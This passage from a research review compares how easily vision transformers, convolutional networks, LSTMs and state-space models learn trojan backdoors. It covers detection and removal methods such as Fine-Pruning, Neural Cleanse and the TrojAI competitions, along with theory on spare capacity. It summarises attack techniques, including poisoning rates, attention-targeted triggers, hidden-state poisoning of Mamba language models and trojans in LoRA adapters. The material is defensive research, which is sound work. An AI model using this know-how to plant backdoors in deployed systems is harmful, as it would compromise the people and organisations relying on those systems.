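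A faint pattern blended into the whole image had an average success rate of 97.1%, against 91.6% for the sticker. This would be expected if attention masks local triggers. Liu, Ma and colleagues found the reverse on a convolutional face-recognition network, where a compact logo beat a watermark on the original data. But the two attacks differ in most other respects, so the reversal may not come from the architecture.

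An attacker can also design the trigger to attract the network's attention. In *DBIA*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2021) did this to three pretrained vision transformers. Like Liu, Ma and colleagues, they had none of the original training data. They adjusted the trigger until the last attention layer gave it as much weight as possible and the background as little as possible. They then retrained a few of the network's units, at most 6% of its weights, to connect the trigger to the target class.

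On average, the trojan worked 91.6% of the time on ImageNet and 91.1% on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5% and 2.4%, respectively. The attack took less than eight minutes on one graphics card. Here wide attention helped the attacker because it let a small patch affect the output directly.

### The same patch on transformers and convolutional networks

In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) put the same ordinary patch on two transformers, ViT and DeiT, and three convolutional networks, VGG11, ResNet18 and BiT, to compare their resistance. They pretrained all five on the same large image collection, then trained them on data in which less than 10% of the images were poisoned. Using the same pretraining data removes a difference that spoiled many of the text comparisons. The table gives success rates for a square in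 the bottom-right corner.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (transformer) | 98.5% | 96.5% | 98.0% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 97.8% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| BiT (convolutional) | 97.1% | 94.8% | 96.9% |
| ResNet18 (convolutional) | 97.2% | 94.3% | 96.2% |
| VGG11 (convolutional) | 97.0% | 91.2% | 88.6% |

ViT was the most vulnerable network on every dataset, one to two points above the highest convolutional result. DeiT was slightly more vulnerable than the convolutional networks on two datasets, but slightly less vulnerable than two of those networks on TinyImageNet. WaNet, a trigger that slightly warps the whole image, succeeded at least 98% of the time on all five networks.

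These gaps are too small to establish that transformers are easier to trojan, but they make it unlikely that attention protects against a local trigger. The convolutional networks differed more from one another. On TinyImageNet, the patch's success rate was eight percentage points lower on VGG11 than on BiT. Abad and colleagues had found that a different VGG network, VGG-19, was usually the easiest of their four to trojan when they kept most of its weights fixed. A network's rank evidently depends on how the researchers train it.

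Doan and colleagues found a larger difference when they removed random patches of the image before classifying it. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, ViT's clean accuracy dropped only slightly even with almost half of the image gone, but its trojan stopped working much sooner. The convolutional networks lost clean accuracy quickly, while the trojan was more likely to survive. The researchers suggested that convolutional networks rely on smaller regions of the image, both to recognise objects and to respond to the trigger.

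On some convolutional networks, the attack success rate rose again as more patches disappeared. When little of the image is left, a network may predict the same class regardless of the input. If that is the target class, these errors count as successful attacks.

Vision transformers learn patch trojans at least as readily as convolutional networks, but other evidence suggests that the trojans may be easier to find afterwards. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) reports that methods that mark which parts of an image led to a decision pick out the trigger in vision transformers but not in convolutional networks. Covering the marked area made the attack on transformers much less successful.

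### Triggers designed on another network

By 2025, attackers were using triggers optimised on their own networks, and these show more clearly where transformers do have an advantage. Feng and colleagues, whose attack on convolutional networks needed only 0.01% of the training images, also tested it on three transformers: ViT, a simplified version called SimpleViT, and CCT, which has convolutional layers before its attention layers.

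The attackers differ in how much they know. The best-informed attacker designs the trigger on the victim's own architecture with similar data. A less informed one has similar data but uses a different architecture, and the least informed has neither similar data nor the victim's architecture. The table averages the published success rates over three datasets and three networks of each type, and it combines attacks that changed the labels of poisoned images with attacks that left them correct.

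| What the attacker knows | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and type of data | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Type of data only | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Neither | 99.9% | 93.3% |

When the attacker had full knowledge, the attack was equally effective on both kinds of network. The paper describes these results as above 99%, which is true of the averages, but individual results on transformers were as low as 93.8%. The transformers' clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 points, whereas some convolutional networks lost more than five points on TinyImageNet, so a user would have been less likely to notice the trojan in a transformer.

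The gap appears only when the attacker doesn't know the architecture. In those tests, Feng and colleagues designed the trigger for the transformers on ResNet-34, a convolutional network. CCT's convolutional layers did not make it unusually vulnerable to that trigger. With the least informed attacker, the attack's average success rate was 93.9% on CCT, 94.6% on SimpleViT and 91.6% on ViT.

*IU* (2026) reports the same pattern for a newer attack, whose nearly invisible trigger was also made with a convolutional network. At the same poisoning rates, the attack worked better on convolutional networks than on ViT, where it still succeeded 75.4% of the time at a rate of 0.62%. The paper attributes this to the two families representing images differently, so that a trigger made for one transfers only partly to the other.

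That is a mismatch between the trigger and the victim, and it may have the same effect in both directions. Neither study seems to have tested this by designing a trigger on a transformer and trying it on convolutional networks. If the success rate fell by as much, transformers would appear resistant only because researchers usually design triggers on convolutional networks.

Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *MEGATRON*, also wrote that attacks designed for convolutional networks do relatively poorly on vision transformers. But they cited an attack that leaves the labels of poisoned images correct, which is harder on any network because the network can learn those labels without using the trigger. Doan and colleagues' results with ordinary attacks, which change the labels, are a clear exception to the general statement.

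Gong and colleagues then built an attack for transformers that leaves the training labels correct. They used their own vision transformer to design a trigger that makes the last attention layer respond to a stamped image as it would to one from the target class. The attack succeeded up to 96% of the time, and over 90% even when they moved the trigger slightly at test time. Li, Zhai and colleagues had found that attacks using a fixed corner trigger failed badly on some convolutional networks when the trigger was moved slightly. The two studies used different triggers and training, but they show that an attack can tolerate such movement without a convolutional network.

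The early advantage of vision transformers has therefore not held up against attackers who design the trigger for a transformer, and it was already absent in the 2022 tests with a plain patch. Vision transformers still have some protection against triggers designed on a different kind of network.

### How a state-space model scans the patches

Visual state-space models bring recurrence to images. They adapt Mamba, a sequence model released in 2023, and the best-known versions are Vision Mamba (ViM) and VMamba. They cut the image into patches as a ViT does, but then read the patches in order and update a state after each one. In simplified form, the update is

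h_i = a_i ⊙ h_(i-1) + b_i x_i

where x_i is the current patch, h_i is the state, and a_i sets how much of the old state survives. The network computes a_i and b_i from the current patch, so it can keep more of the state after some patches than after others. This resembles the LSTM's rule for its cell state, with a_i in the role of the forget gate. Since no tanh squeezes the state between steps, the old state has a purely linear effect on the new one once the gates are set.

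The first comparisons suggested that state-space models resist trojans. In *When Visual State Space Model Meets Backdoor Attacks*, Nagaonkar, Tripathi and Mishra (2025) compared VMamba with a ResNet, a ViT and MLP-mixer, which combines patches through fully connected layers without attention or a state. They concluded that VMamba was the least susceptible.

Deshmukh, Nagaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *BadScan*, found a similar result with three existing attacks: a patch, a warp and a reflection blended into the image. The two teams overlap, so this is not independent confirmation. They also used a measure other than the attack success rate, dividing each network's accuracy on clean images by its accuracy on triggered ones, so a fall from 90% to 45% would give a ratio of 2. VMamba's accuracy fell by the smallest proportion. But the ratio counts every mistake, including images assigned to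 a wrong class the attacker did not choose.

Nagaonkar and colleagues also designed their own attack, which invisibly changes an image by altering a mathematical factorisation of its pixels. The attack's success rates on one pair of ImageNet classes complicate their conclusion.

| Network | How it combines parts of the image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Convolution | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 64.0% |
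| ViT | Attention | 46.8% |
| VMamba | State-space scan | 40.0% |
| MLP-mixer | Fully connected layers | 38.8% |

The two convolutional networks were the most vulnerable here, by at least 17 points. This is one of the larger gaps supporting the claim about convolutional networks, and the attack was far from perfect on any network, which left room for a gap. But the recurrent state can't be the main reason for VMamba's low rate, because Nagaonkar and colleagues recorded an even lower rate on MLP-mixer, which has no state. The test also used only one pair of classes, which is a narrow basis for ranking architectures.

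### What the forget gate does to a trigger

The usual explanation for VMamba's resistance is that its state does not retain the trigger. Wu and Zhang (2025) argued in *BadViM* that a trigger in a single patch changes the state sharply but the gate soon removes the change, while a faint pattern across the whole image affects the state again with every patch.

A short calculation shows how large the difference could be. The effect of a trigger in one patch fades as a value stored in an LSTM cell does. If the gate has the same value a at every step and the trigger adds an amount d to the state at every one of N patches, the effect that remains at the end is

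d × (1 − a^N) / (1 − a)

With 196 patches and a gate of 0.9, a trigger that adds d at every patch contributes 10d to the final state, while one that adds d only at a patch in the middle of the sequence contributes about 0.00003d. With a gate of 0.99, the figures are 86d and 0.37d. A visible sticker has a much larger d than a faint pattern, which might make up for the loss at a gate of 0.99 but is unlikely to at 0.9.

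The calculation also shows a weakness in the argument that forgetting protects these models. Most researchers put the trigger patch in the bottom-right corner, which is the last patch when a network reads the image row by row, so the trigger has no time to fade from the state. ViM also scans in both directions, so a patch that comes early in one scan comes late in the other. And because the gates depend on the image and on weights that training can adjust, the network may learn to keep the trigger. If forgetting does protect these models, a patch in the middle should work worse than one in the corner, but Wu and Zhang did not test this.

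They tested only the other half of their argument, that a trigger spread across the whole image works. They measured how sensitive each network was to different frequencies, using a method from the FreqBack attack on time series, and built a faint pattern from the frequencies that disturbed it most. During training, they also pushed the network's internal representation of each triggered image towards the average for the target class. This requires full control of training, so the results are weak evidence about attacks that only poison the training data.

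### The same kind of network with and without a state

One of Wu and Zhang's networks, MambaOut, comes close to an ablation of recurrence because it resembles the Mamba networks but has no state-space part. It is a convolutional network with gates that control how much of each filter's response passes on. The table gives the success rates of their attack and, where they published them, those of an older attack they used for comparison. The ImageNet tests used 100 classes.

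| Network | State-space part | New attack, CIFAR-10 | New attack, ImageNet | Older attack, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | Yes | 99.8% | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| VMamba | Yes | 99.5% | 100% | Not given |
| MambaOut | No | 98.0% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-18 | No | 100% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

With the new attack, the networks with a state-space part were one to two points more vulnerable than MambaOut. With the older attack, ViM was 0.4 points less vulnerable. Neither result suggests that a state-space part makes much difference once the attacker has this much control. On CIFAR-10, the most and the least vulnerable of the four networks were both convolutional.

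Even the small gap with the new attack may have another cause. Wu and Zhang designed the attack for models with a state, and one of its two components works by steering that state, so the attack may have been less suited to MambaOut. They also downloaded ViM, VMamba and MambaOut from three separate sources, so the networks differ in more than whether they have a state-space part.

A better test would train one network design twice, with and without that part, on data with only a few poisoned images. The low poisoning rate matters most, because in the speech experiments an LSTM was harder to trojan only when the trigger was weak or the poisoned examples were few. Success rates of 98% to 100% are too high to show such a difference.

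### Recurrent language models

State-space models have also brought recurrence back to language models, where forgetting can be a weakness. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, found that short phrases can overwrite much of an ordinary Mamba model's state and make it lose earlier information, an effect they did not see in pure transformers. This isn't a trojan, since nobody had tampered with the model's training, but it suggests that a trojan's trigger might also exploit forgetting by erasing the evidence for the correct answer just before the model responds.

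## Finding and removing trojans in convolutional and recurrent networks

The comparisons so far mostly measured how readily a network learns a trojan. An architecture might also be more vulnerable because its trojans are harder to find or remove. There is less evidence on this, because researchers designed most early defences for convolutional image networks and seldom tried them on recurrent ones.

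### Removing inactive neurons

*Fine-Pruning* builds on the finding in *BadNets* that some units become active only when the trigger is present. The defender runs clean data through the suspect network, records the average output of each filter in the last convolutional layer, and deletes filters one at a time, starting with the least active. They stop when accuracy on clean data has fallen by more than a set amount (4% in the experiments).

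The researchers tested this on trojaned networks for faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. Each trojan stopped working well once they had removed 68% to 82% of the filters, while clean accuracy stayed close to its original level. Pruning reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on spoken digits and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

However, an attacker who expects pruning can train the trojan to share filters with the network's ordinary task. The researchers therefore added fine-tuning, which is brief further training on clean data. Fine-tuning often fails by itself because filters that output zero on clean data don't affect the answer, so training doesn't change their weights. The table shows the attack success rate against the original trojans.

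| Network | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Against trojans designed to survive pruning, the combined defence reduced the attack success rate to 0% on faces and speech and to 36.6% on traffic signs. The traffic-sign trojan was harder to defeat partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points, and rose on traffic signs.

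All three networks were convolutional and used ReLU, and the researchers were unsure, with good reason, whether the defence would work on recurrent ones. A ReLU unit that outputs zero is inactive, but an LSTM's hidden units range from −1 to 1, and zero has no special meaning. Suppose a navigation agent has a unit that outputs −0.9 when the agent is heading for the user's corner and 0.9 when it is heading for the attacker's. A defender who ranked units by the magnitude of their output on clean inputs would keep this one. Deleting it would remove the agent's normal goal along with the attacker's.

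The LSTM agent of Yang and colleagues may have stored its normal and trojan goals in the same few units, since changing those units by hand could switch its destination in either direction. Pruning might still work on an LSTM whose trojan has its own units, but the experiments in *Fine-Pruning* can't show how common that is.

### Rebuilding the trigger from the network

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches for the trigger. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, explain that it relies on a shortcut in the trojaned network, where one small change can move any input into the target class. For each class, the defender looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every image to that class. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the rest, it is probably the target class, and its patch is an estimate of the trigger.

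The search changes an image x into

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

where t is the colour of the patch at each pixel and m, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the patch covers that pixel. The defender adjusts m and t to make the network choose the class while keeping the sum of m small. They can do this by gradient descent, because the network's output changes smoothly with the brightness of each pixel. The computer calculates, for all pixels at once, whether a slight change would raise the class's score, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats.

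Suppose a four-pixel trigger makes a trojaned digit network output 7. The search might have to change 40 or 50 pixels to turn every digit into a 3, but only about four to turn every digit into a 7.

The comparison between classes needs at least three classes, so it doesn't work on a classifier that only separates positive reviews from negative ones. It also fails on trojans that raise the predicted digit by one, because the trigger then doesn't lead to any single class. Xu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on such trojans in two image networks, and it did little better than guessing.

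### Why words are harder to search than pixels

A text classifier's input is a list of words from a fixed vocabulary. A defender can make a pixel 1% brighter but can only replace a word with another word, so they can't approach a text trigger in small steps. Trying every phrase is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 3.2 × 10^21 five-word phrases.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, contrasts images with text. With an image network, one can calculate the effect of small changes all the way back to the input, which the report calls a boon to methods that reconstruct triggers.

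Some methods partly avoid the problem. A text network first converts each word into a list of numbers, and a defender with access to this step can adjust the numbers by gradient descent. However, the result may not match any real word, and the nearest real words may not activate the trojan. A defender can also train a second network to write candidate phrases, then test those phrases.

This difficulty comes from the data, not from recurrence. Xu and colleagues' text classifier was convolutional, yet they still had to work with word embeddings instead of the words themselves. Their speech classifier was an LSTM, but its input was a spectrogram, whose values can vary continuously like the pixels of an image.

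Neural Cleanse worked well on that LSTM. Xu and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. Neural Cleanse reached 91.2% on LSTMs with a trigger in part of the recording and 96.7% with a trigger blended into all of it. For the same two trigger types, it reached only 53.7% and 57.2% on convolutional networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. It reached 92.4% and 89.9% on convolutional digit networks, so convolution does not explain the low CIFAR-10 scores.

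### Scoring words by an LSTM's memory

Chen and Dai, who also carried out the 2019 attack on LSTM text classifiers, developed a defence that relies on the LSTM processing text one step at a time. In *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, the defender has the poisoned training data and a network trained on it, but no data known to be clean. The defender tries to find a word from the trigger, deletes the texts in which it is important, and trains a new network on the rest.

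The method gives each word two scores. One measures how much the hidden state changes when the LSTM reads the word:

f_1 = max |h_i − h_(i-1)|

The other measures how much the last hidden state changes if the defender deletes the word and runs the text again:

f_2 = max |h_last − h'_last|

Here h'_last is the last hidden state without the word. In both cases the maximum is taken over all the hidden units, so a large change in one unit is enough for a high score.

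Suppose an LSTM has two hidden units and the trigger contains the word "flies". Reading this word moves the hidden state from (0.1, −0.2) to (0.2, 0.6), so f_1 is 0.8. The last hidden state is (0.3, 0.7) with the word and (0.2, 0) without it, so f_2 is 0.7. The word's total score is 1.5, whereas a word such as "the" might score less than 0.1.

The defender keeps the five highest-scoring words in each text. Many of these will be ordinary words that happen to matter in that text, so the next step looks for words that matter in many texts with the same label. For each pair of word and label, the method calculates

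g = (average score) × log(n) × log(s/n)

where n is the number of texts in which the word was among the top five, s is the square of a tenth of the number of training texts, and the logarithms are to base 10. With 25,000 reviews, s is 6.25 million. A word that reached the top five in only one review gets a g of zero, because log(1) = 0. For a word in three reviews, the two logarithms multiply its average score by 3.0, and for a word in 500 reviews, by 11.1. A trigger word should have both a high average score and a high count. The defender takes the word with the highest g and removes every text that has it in its top five.

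Chen and Dai tested the method on four datasets, with six trigger sentences for each. The table averages their results.

| Dataset | Poisoned texts removed | Share of removed texts that were poisoned | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 99.1% | 95.9% | 98.9% | 12.9% |
| DBpedia encyclopedia entries | 99.0% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | 97.9% | 99.8% | 94.5% | 1.5% |
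| Reuters news | 98.4% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 3.7% |

The 12.9% left on the film reviews is probably ordinary error rather than a surviving trojan, since a clean network misclassified 13.3% of those reviews. The clearest remaining effect was on Reuters, where one trigger still worked 11.7% of the time after the method missed about nine poisoned articles.

When the training data was clean, the method still removed 0.9% to 6.9% of it, and accuracy fell by up to three percentage points. This matters because a defender usually doesn't know whether there is a trojan.

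These results are better than those of *Fine-Pruning* on traffic signs, but they don't show that trojans are easier to remove from LSTMs. Chen and Dai's defender could delete the poisoned examples and retrain from scratch, while the defender in *Fine-Pruning* had to repair a finished network. Chen and Dai's triggers were also all fixed sentences. If a trojan responds to a grammatical structure or a translator's style instead, there might be no single word that reveals it.

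Recurrence may have helped Chen and Dai's defense a little. A defender can score a word in any text classifier by deleting it and measuring the effect, but f_1 needs a state that changes word by word, which a convolutional network doesn't have. Chen and Dai did not report how well either score works alone, so it's hard to tell how much f_1 contributed.

### One detector on both families

Xu and colleagues also proposed a detector, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, and tested it on convolutional networks and LSTMs. It is a classifier that takes other networks' outputs as its input. To build it, the defender trains 2,048 clean networks and 2,048 trojaned ones on a clean dataset about 2% the size of the full training set. The trojaned networks have random triggers, target classes and poisoning rates, so that the detector doesn't rely on assuming a particular attack.

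The defender then gives every network the same ten inputs and trains a small second network, the meta-classifier, to tell from the outputs whether a network has a trojan. Training also adjusts the inputs to find those on which clean and trojaned networks differ most. Testing a suspect network takes only a few milliseconds, and the defender usually needs only its outputs. For text, the defender also needs access to the step that turns words into numbers.

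The table gives the AUC on 256 clean and 256 trojaned networks for each type of trigger. A local trigger replaced part of an image or recording, or added one or two words to a review.

| Task | Architecture | Local trigger | Blended trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Convolutional | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Film reviews | Convolutional | 89.2% | Not applicable |
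| Spoken commands | LSTM | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Electricity use | LSTM with attention | 98.1% | 100.0% |

The detector averaged 99.5% on the LSTMs and 95.3% on the convolutional networks. Each task used only one architecture, so this difference may not come from architecture. The detector did as well on the convolutional digit networks as on the LSTMs, so the task seems to explain more of the difference. Detection was worst on photographs and film reviews, where clean networks were right only 61% and 75% of the time. A clean network that makes many mistakes may be harder to tell from a trojaned one.

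The attackers poisoned between 5% and 50% of the data, so the results provide little evidence about trojans planted with only a handful of examples. In the speech experiments, the architectures differed most when only a handful of examples were poisoned.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether the detector works on an architecture it wasn't trained on. They used six image networks, trained the detector on five, and tested it on the sixth. The AUC was between 81% and 90%. All six were convolutional, so the test doesn't show whether a detector trained on convolutional networks could find a trojan in an LSTM.

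An attacker who knew every detail of the detector could train a trojaned network to pass it. The researchers therefore gave part of the detector random values that the attacker couldn't know. When attackers tried to evade this version, its AUC was 76% to 95% on the convolutional networks and 89% to 97% on the LSTMs.

### The TrojAI competitions

TrojAI produced by far the largest collection of trojaned networks. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the programme in 2020 to develop ways of finding trojans in finished networks. The organisers trained 19,264 networks, about half of them with trojans, and research teams submitted detectors to be tested on unseen networks. The networks' tasks ranged from image and text classification to navigation, and some tasks appeared in several rounds.

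Rounds 4 and 6, both from early 2021, are roughly comparable. Round 4 used 288 image classifiers, at a time when image networks were still mostly convolutional. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* reports that the Round 6 test set had 480 networks that classified the sentiment of product reviews, half of them trojaned. The text rounds, including Round 6, used classifiers with LSTM and GRU layers. A pretrained language model converted the text into numbers before it reached these classifiers.

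In Round 4, the successful detectors of the two leading teams had average AUCs of 90.2% and 91.2%. In Round 6, the average over three teams was 90.7%. Reese and colleagues included only detectors that had passed a quality threshold, normally an AUC of at least 85%, which would make the averages similar even if one round had been much harder.

The best entry in each round is a better guide. The organisers scored entries by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and a perfect one scores 0. The best score on the image networks was 0.322, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 72% every time. The best on the text networks was 0.256, equivalent to 77%. Trojans were slightly easier to find in the text networks, but the rounds used different triggers, and the image round included trojans that worked on only one class of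 object. The pretrained language model may also have detected the trigger before the recurrent layers received it.

Reese and colleagues also measured how much a network's architecture affected detection within each round. Architecture changed the detectors' accuracy by about half a percentage point on average in Round 4, and by no more than two points in Round 6. It made more difference to some detectors in a later image round. One team's detectors were right about 95% of the time on ResNet-50, 77% on a vision transformer and 67% on MobileNet v2. The largest gap was therefore between two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNet v2.

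Across the programme, Reese and colleagues concluded that the choice among well-known architectures often makes little difference to detectors, while training settings such as the learning rate and number of epochs have a significant effect. They also concluded that techniques developed for images often fail on text, because the data and the network structure both differ, and that teams needed a lot of work to adapt.

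Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, are more optimistic about moving between domains. They trained a classifier directly on the weights of many clean and trojaned networks, and it worked well across many of the existing datasets and domains. The two conclusions are compatible if the defender can get example networks from each new domain to train on. Reese and colleagues found that weight-based methods work best on smaller networks when such examples are available, and that reconstructing the trigger was arguably the most successful approach on larger ones.

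Neither approach was enough for large language models. In the October 2024 round, the submitted detectors had AUCs below 60%. Removing a trojan completely without damaging the network also remains unsolved, according to Reese and colleagues. The apparent advantage of LSTMs in *TrojanTime*'s unlearning experiment came mostly from one small dataset and doesn't change this.

### Trojans that outlast their trigger

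Memory could make a trojan harder to find if the network's behaviour changes only after the trigger has gone. TrojAI tested this in a 2024 round called Colorful Memory. An agent saw an object in a room, walked down a corridor to a junction, and had to turn towards whichever of two objects matched it. By then the first object was out of sight, so the agent had to remember it. The trigger was a pattern of colours on the walls, which also went out of sight before the agent reached either object. A trojaned agent had to remember the pattern and go to the wrong object.

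Seventeen detectors from five teams passed the quality threshold on recurrent networks, which the organisers had thought might be harder to check. The detectors' average AUC was 94.7%, and the best reached 98.1%. The average was 98.9% in an earlier round, where agents crossed a field of lava and didn't need memory for their normal task. The memory round was therefore a little harder, but it had only 48 networks and a different task, so the gap is weak evidence that memory makes trojans harder to detect. Detectors can evidently find a persistent trojan when they can examine the whole network.

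STRIP, one of the methods that check single inputs, blends each input with several clean ones. A normal network's predictions then become uncertain, while a trojaned network's remain confident if the trigger is present. This can work on a recurrent network when the trigger and the answer belong to the same recording. Xu and colleagues adapted STRIP to score whole networks, and the adapted version had AUCs of 90% and 86% on their speech LSTMs.

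The navigation agent, however, saw the orange patch only at step 12. A check on each observation could raise an alarm at that step but not later, because every subsequent observation is clean even though the agent is now walking to the attacker's corner. A tester who clears the agent's memory before each observation would also miss the change of destination, because they would see only the agent's next move. Neither method is likely to detect a sequential trigger.

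To catch such a trojan by testing, the defender has to run whole episodes, insert possible triggers at different moments, and watch what the agent does long afterwards. None of these studies measured how many persistent trojans a test on single inputs would miss. The defender could also watch the memory cells for a step response, but a clean agent's cells may show one too.

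## Why any network can learn a trojan: spare capacity and training data

Researchers have put trojans into convolutional networks, LSTMs, GRUs, transformers, state-space models and networks with only fully connected layers. These networks process their inputs in very different ways, so trojans must work partly because of what the networks have in common. Most of them can fit more than their main task requires, and all of them learn from examples that an attacker may have altered.

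### Memorisation capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) makes the idea of spare capacity precise. It considers a two-class classifier, a true rule that labels every input correctly, and a trigger that doesn't change an input's true label, just as a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. The classifier's hypothesis class is the set of rules it could learn.

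Stop signs with the sticker are a group of inputs that never occurs in clean data. A classifier has room to memorise either label for this group if its hypothesis class contains one rule that labels the whole group "stop" and another that labels it "speed limit", and both are correct on clean data. The classifier's memorisation capacity is the largest number of separate groups of this kind for which the class contains a rule for every combination of labels, with each rule correct on clean data. A capacity of two, for example, requires four rules, one for each way of labelling the two groups.

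Manoj and Blum proved that a poisoning attack of this kind can succeed if and only if the memorisation capacity is at least one. Only groups that the attacker's triggers can produce count towards the capacity. With a capacity of k, the attacker can insert k trojans with different triggers at once.

The first half of the proof assumes a capacity of at least one. This means that some rule is correct on all clean data and gives the attacker's label to all triggered inputs, so it makes no mistakes on the poisoned training set. The learner minimizes training mistakes, so it will find this rule or another that makes none. A rule that makes no mistakes on a large enough random sample will probably make few on new inputs of the same kind. This holds separately for the clean and the poisoned examples, so the learned rule has high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate.

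The second half of the argument assumes that an attack has succeeded. Triggered inputs must then be absent from the clean data, because the trojan would otherwise cause mistakes there. The learned rule agrees with the true rule on clean data but gives triggered inputs the attacker's label instead of the correct one. The classifier could therefore have learned either label for triggered inputs, so its capacity was at least one.

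### A linear example

Suppose each input has three coordinates. In clean data, x_1 and x_2 lie between −1 and 1, and x_3 is always 0. The correct label is positive if x_1 + x_2 is above zero and negative if it is below. A linear classifier can get every label right with the score

x_1 + x_2

The trigger changes x_3 to 1, and the attacker wants every triggered input to come out positive. Training on poisoned data might produce the score

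x_1 + x_2 + 5x_3

On clean data the last term is zero, so no score or label changes. On triggered data the score is at least −1 − 1 + 5 = 3, so the label is always positive. The attack success rate is therefore 100%, and clean accuracy is unchanged.

Manoj and Blum proved a general version. If inputs have d coordinates but clean data vary in only s independent directions, a linear classifier has a memorisation capacity of at least d − s, which is 3 − 2 = 1 in the three-coordinate example. They also proved that if d is large enough compared with s, and the classes are well separated, a random direction will probably work as a trigger. The attacker then doesn't need to know which directions the clean data leave unused. In *BadNets*, the corner pixel that was dark in every clean digit image corresponds to x_3.

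There is no spare capacity if clean data fill all three dimensions. If x_3 ranged from −1 to 1 in clean data and were unrelated to the label, a weight of 5 on it would cause errors on many clean inputs, and even a tiny weight would cause a few.

This result only rules out a perfect trojan whose triggered inputs stay within the range of the clean data. If a trigger set x_3 to 100, a weight of 0.021 would be enough, because −2 + 2.1 is above zero. The trojan would work every time, and clean accuracy would hardly fall, because that weight would change clean scores by at most 0.021.

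Neural networks have the same freedom in a more complicated form. The hand-built checkerboard detector outputs zero on every image without the checkerboard, so its final weight can take any value without affecting clean accuracy. An attacker can use an LSTM cell that changes only when the trigger appears in the same way. A network large enough for realistic images or text probably always has a capacity of at least one. This explains why trojans are possible in so many architectures, but not why some networks learn them from fewer examples.

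### How quickly a classifier learns a trojan

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, studied the speed of learning. They trained classifiers to minimise

(loss on clean examples) + β × (loss on poisoned examples) + λ × (size of the weights)

At β = 0 the poisoned examples have no influence, and at β = 1 they count as much as clean ones. The researchers raised β gradually, plotted the loss on triggered test inputs, and called the result a backdoor learning curve. The lower the β at which the curve falls, the more easily the classifier learns the trojan. The other setting, λ, controls regularisation, here a penalty on large weights.

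They first tested simple classifiers, some linear and some with curved boundaries, on pairs of classes such as airplanes and frogs. Stronger regularisation flattened the curve. With some settings, the classifier stayed highly accurate on clean data while the trojan mostly failed. Fewer settings achieved this when the trigger was larger or more visible.

The linear example suggests why. If the trigger changes x_3 by only 0.1, and the other two weights stay at 1, the classifier needs a weight above 20 to outweigh a clean score of −2. A penalty on squared weights would then be over 400 for the trojan and only 2 for the main task. If the trigger changes x_3 by 1, a weight just above 2 is enough, and the penalty for the trojan is about 4. Regularisation can therefore block a faint trigger with little effect on the main task, but it does not block a strong one.

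Cinà and colleagues also trained two pretrained convolutional networks of different sizes on photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a pattern covering the whole image, meant to make the network assign each picture to the next class in the list. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Poisoning rate | Epochs of training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 72.0% |
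| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 80.7% |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 95.1% |

The larger network was more vulnerable in all four settings, by about 30 points at the lower poisoning rate and six at the higher one. Training for longer also helped the attacker, though by less than one point at 15% poisoning. Tripling the number of poisoned images had a bigger effect on ResNet-18 than switching to the larger network did.

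Spare capacity may not be the only reason for the gap. ResNet-50's clean accuracy was also 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. A trojan that moves each picture to the next class works only if the network recognises the original class, so a better classifier has an advantage even without more spare capacity.

### Whether larger networks are more vulnerable

Larger networks also learned trojans more readily in most other experiments. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) attacked models that learn to match related inputs, such as an image and its caption. A model with one million weights never learned the trojan, one with five million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time. In the speech study, the large convolutional network learned short tones more readily than the small one.

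*Attack of the Tails* (2020) tested how network size affects an attack on federated learning that uses unusual inputs instead of an added trigger. In one task, the researchers varied the width of the network's embedding and hidden layers from 25 to 200. The attack was easy at widths of 100 or more and became harder as the network shrank, but the smaller networks were also less accurate at their main task.

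*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines trojans in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed language model. A reliable trojan took at least 23 poisoned examples on a model with 1.5 billion weights, but no more than 15 on one with 7 billion.

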